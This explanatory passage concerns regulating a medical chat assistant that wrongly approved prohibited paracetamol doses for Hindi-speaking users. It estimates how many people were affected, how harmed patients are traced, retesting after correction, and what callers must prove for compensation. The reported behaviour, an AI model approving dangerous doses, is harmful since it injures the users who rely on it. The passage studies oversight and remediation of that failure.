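Estimating how many people received the advice is harder. Suppose private statistics show 40,000 dosage questions a week in Hindi, and donated chats suggest that 5% of them propose a prohibited dose. Then 2,000 people a week ask about a prohibited dose, and at a failure rate of 8%, about 160 of them receive a wrong approval. The range of failure rates from the tests alone puts that number between 100 and 240. If the share of prohibited doses could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, an 8% failure rate gives 64 to 320. Without a count of dosage questions, the regulator can report the failure rate but not the number of people who received wrong approvals.

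To find people who were hurt after using the assistant, the regulator asks poison centres and hospitals to question everyone with a paracetamol overdose about where they got their advice. Doctors also have to ask what each patient had planned to do before opening the chat. The search will miss anyone who died or never sought help.

Once the deployer has corrected the assistant, testers ask it 300 new questions about prohibited doses and 300 about permitted ones. If the assistant gives no prohibited doses and still rarely refuses the permitted questions, the regulator can lift the restriction and run a smaller test every week. The deployer also shows a correction to everyone who uses the app in Hindi.

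The three callers may still want compensation. They can cite the 8% failure rate, much as the pacemaker patients' insurers relied on the failure rate of a whole group, and their matching accounts support one another. But each still has to persuade a court that the assistant gave her that answer and that she took the tablets because of it. A signed copy of the chat on her phone would have settled what the assistant told her.
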